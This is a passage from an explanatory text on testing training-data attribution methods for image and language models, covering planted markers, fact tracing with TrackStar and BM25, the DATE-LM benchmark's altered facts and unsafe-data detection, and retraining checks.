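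A method can also succeed by naming the same unusual examples for every input. Lin and colleagues guarded against this by planting three markers at once, each in 20 images. For any one prediction, only the images with the same marker count as correct, so naming all 60 marked images every time would make only a third of the answers right. Their method got between 96.3% and 97.4% right. Representer points seem prone to this fault, since Lin and colleagues found that two unmarked images with the same predicted class often shared more than 70% of their named training images.

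Surface similarity is a harder problem. If the marker is a rare word, a text search finds every marked example without using the model. Researchers can report the search results next to the attribution scores, or apply the same score to a model that hasn't learned the task, as in the comparison with the general-purpose sentence encoder. They can also add decoys, which are training examples with the marker and the correct label. Decoys look like the planted examples but have the opposite effect on the model, so they should appear as opponents, whereas a text search would rank both kinds together.

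Finally, the designer has to know the flaw, and may be wrong about it. Real developers don't know what they are looking for, so researchers can run a user study in which participants aren't told the flaw. To check that the flawed examples actually cause the prediction, researchers can train a second model without them and see whether the prediction disappears.

### Tracing facts in language models

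For language models, the most common known source is a sentence that states a fact. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) uses sentences annotated with the facts they express. The model has to fill in a hidden part of one sentence, and any other sentence that expresses the same fact counts as a source. The paper also sets a standard baseline, BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

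Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues ran this kind of test on a much larger scale in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million web passages and searched all of them for the sources of 5,415 facts. Their method, TrackStar, is a gradient cosine with corrections that resemble the inverse Hessian.

They measured how often the top ten passages included one that supported the fact, using another model to judge support. They also computed the tail-patch score for the correct answer by taking one more training step on each named passage.

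| Method | A supporting passage in the top ten | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Text-embedding search | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 finds passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar retrieves change the model more. In a separate search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the sentences annotated as stating the fact had a tail-patch score of 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for those TrackStar retrieved. A passage can state a fact without being the main reason the model learned it. BM25 doesn't use the model, so its success can't be evidence of faithfulness.

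Many of TrackStar's other passages were plausible influences. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about an Ethiopian-American professor called Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have guessed from the first name. Other passages were irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

The tail-patch score somewhat favors gradient methods, because it measures the effect of a training step, which is close to what a gradient score predicts. But the gradient dot product did very badly on it too, often returning long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. As models grew and trained on more text, the passages TrackStar retrieved stated the facts more often, so the two standards may agree more for stronger models.

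### Changed facts and decoys

*DATE-LM*, a language-model benchmark, makes fact tracing harder for a text search by replacing a name in the supporting training text with a related but wrong one, such as Google in place of Microsoft. This creates a consistent but false fact and removes much of the word overlap that BM25 depends on.

On Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters, BM25 then found 30.5% of the supporting texts in its top 50, compared with 37.6% for hidden-feature similarity and 49.3% for the gradient cosine. On Llama-3.1-8B, feature similarity and the gradient cosine were almost equal, at 62.5% and 62.6%, and the gradient dot product fell to 22.6%. Gradients have a clear advantage over a word search here, but not always over comparing hidden features, which takes much less compute. The designers also retrained models without the texts identified by attribution methods, and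 report that removing these texts changed the models' factual answers the most.

Another part of the benchmark mixes fewer than 100 unsafe conversations into 10,000 harmless ones. Each method scores the training data against other unsafe examples and should rank the unsafe conversations first. In the harder version, the harmless data includes decoys in which a user makes a toxic request and the model refuses. The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and below 0.01 for a random one. All the scores except the classifier's come from Llama-3.1-8B.

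| Method | Without decoys | With decoys |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Similarity of hidden features | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |

Feature similarity looks almost perfect without decoys but loses much of its lead when they are added, which suggests that it was partly matching the style of the requests. The gradient scores drop too, even though a refusal teaches the model the opposite of an unsafe answer. WildGuard's results barely change. A developer who only wants to remove unsafe text would do better with a good classifier, but a classifier doesn't show which text caused a particular output.

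### Checking the cause by retraining

A supporting sentence or an unsafe conversation in the training data may not have caused a given output. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) check this before they test any method. They train one language model on all the text and another without the sentences thought to teach a particular fact or grammatical pattern. They keep only the test items that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.

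For grammar, the check usually confirmed the cause. One pattern concerns words such as "anymore", which is correct in "I'm not playing anymore" but not in "I'm playing anymore". Without the sentences that show this pattern, accuracy on such pairs fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Facts were much harder to remove. The model trained on Wikipedia got about 660 of the 3,221 facts right that the text gave enough evidence for. Sindlinger and colleagues then removed every sentence that mentioned both names in one of those 660 facts, along with many sentences that mentioned only one. The retrained model still got about 400 of the 660 right, so most of the facts didn't depend on the sentences that looked like their source. It also got roughly 160 facts right that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the loss of competing answers.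 But they trained each model only once, so random variation may also explain some of the 261 lost facts.

They then used three gradient-based methods to rank the training sentences and counted how many of the top ten came from the removed set. The best results were 86% for sentences such as "there are few cars", about 50% for two other grammatical patterns, and 30% for reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself". For facts, the best results were 35% on a collection of openly licensed text and 26% on Wikipedia.

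BM25, a word search, found the reflexive pronouns perfectly, matched the best attribution method on one other pattern and did worse on the rest, including facts. The rankings used each training sentence's score for a correct test sentence minus its score for a nearly identical incorrect one. This makes the task easy for a word search when the two test sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself". Developers rarely have such a matched pair, and without one the attribution methods did much worse on reflexive pronouns and words such as "anymore".

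Some sentences counted as errors may be real influences. A model could learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee", which has no reflexive pronoun. For facts on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both.

The results also show a drawback of dividing out gradient length, which all three methods did. About 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the division, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.
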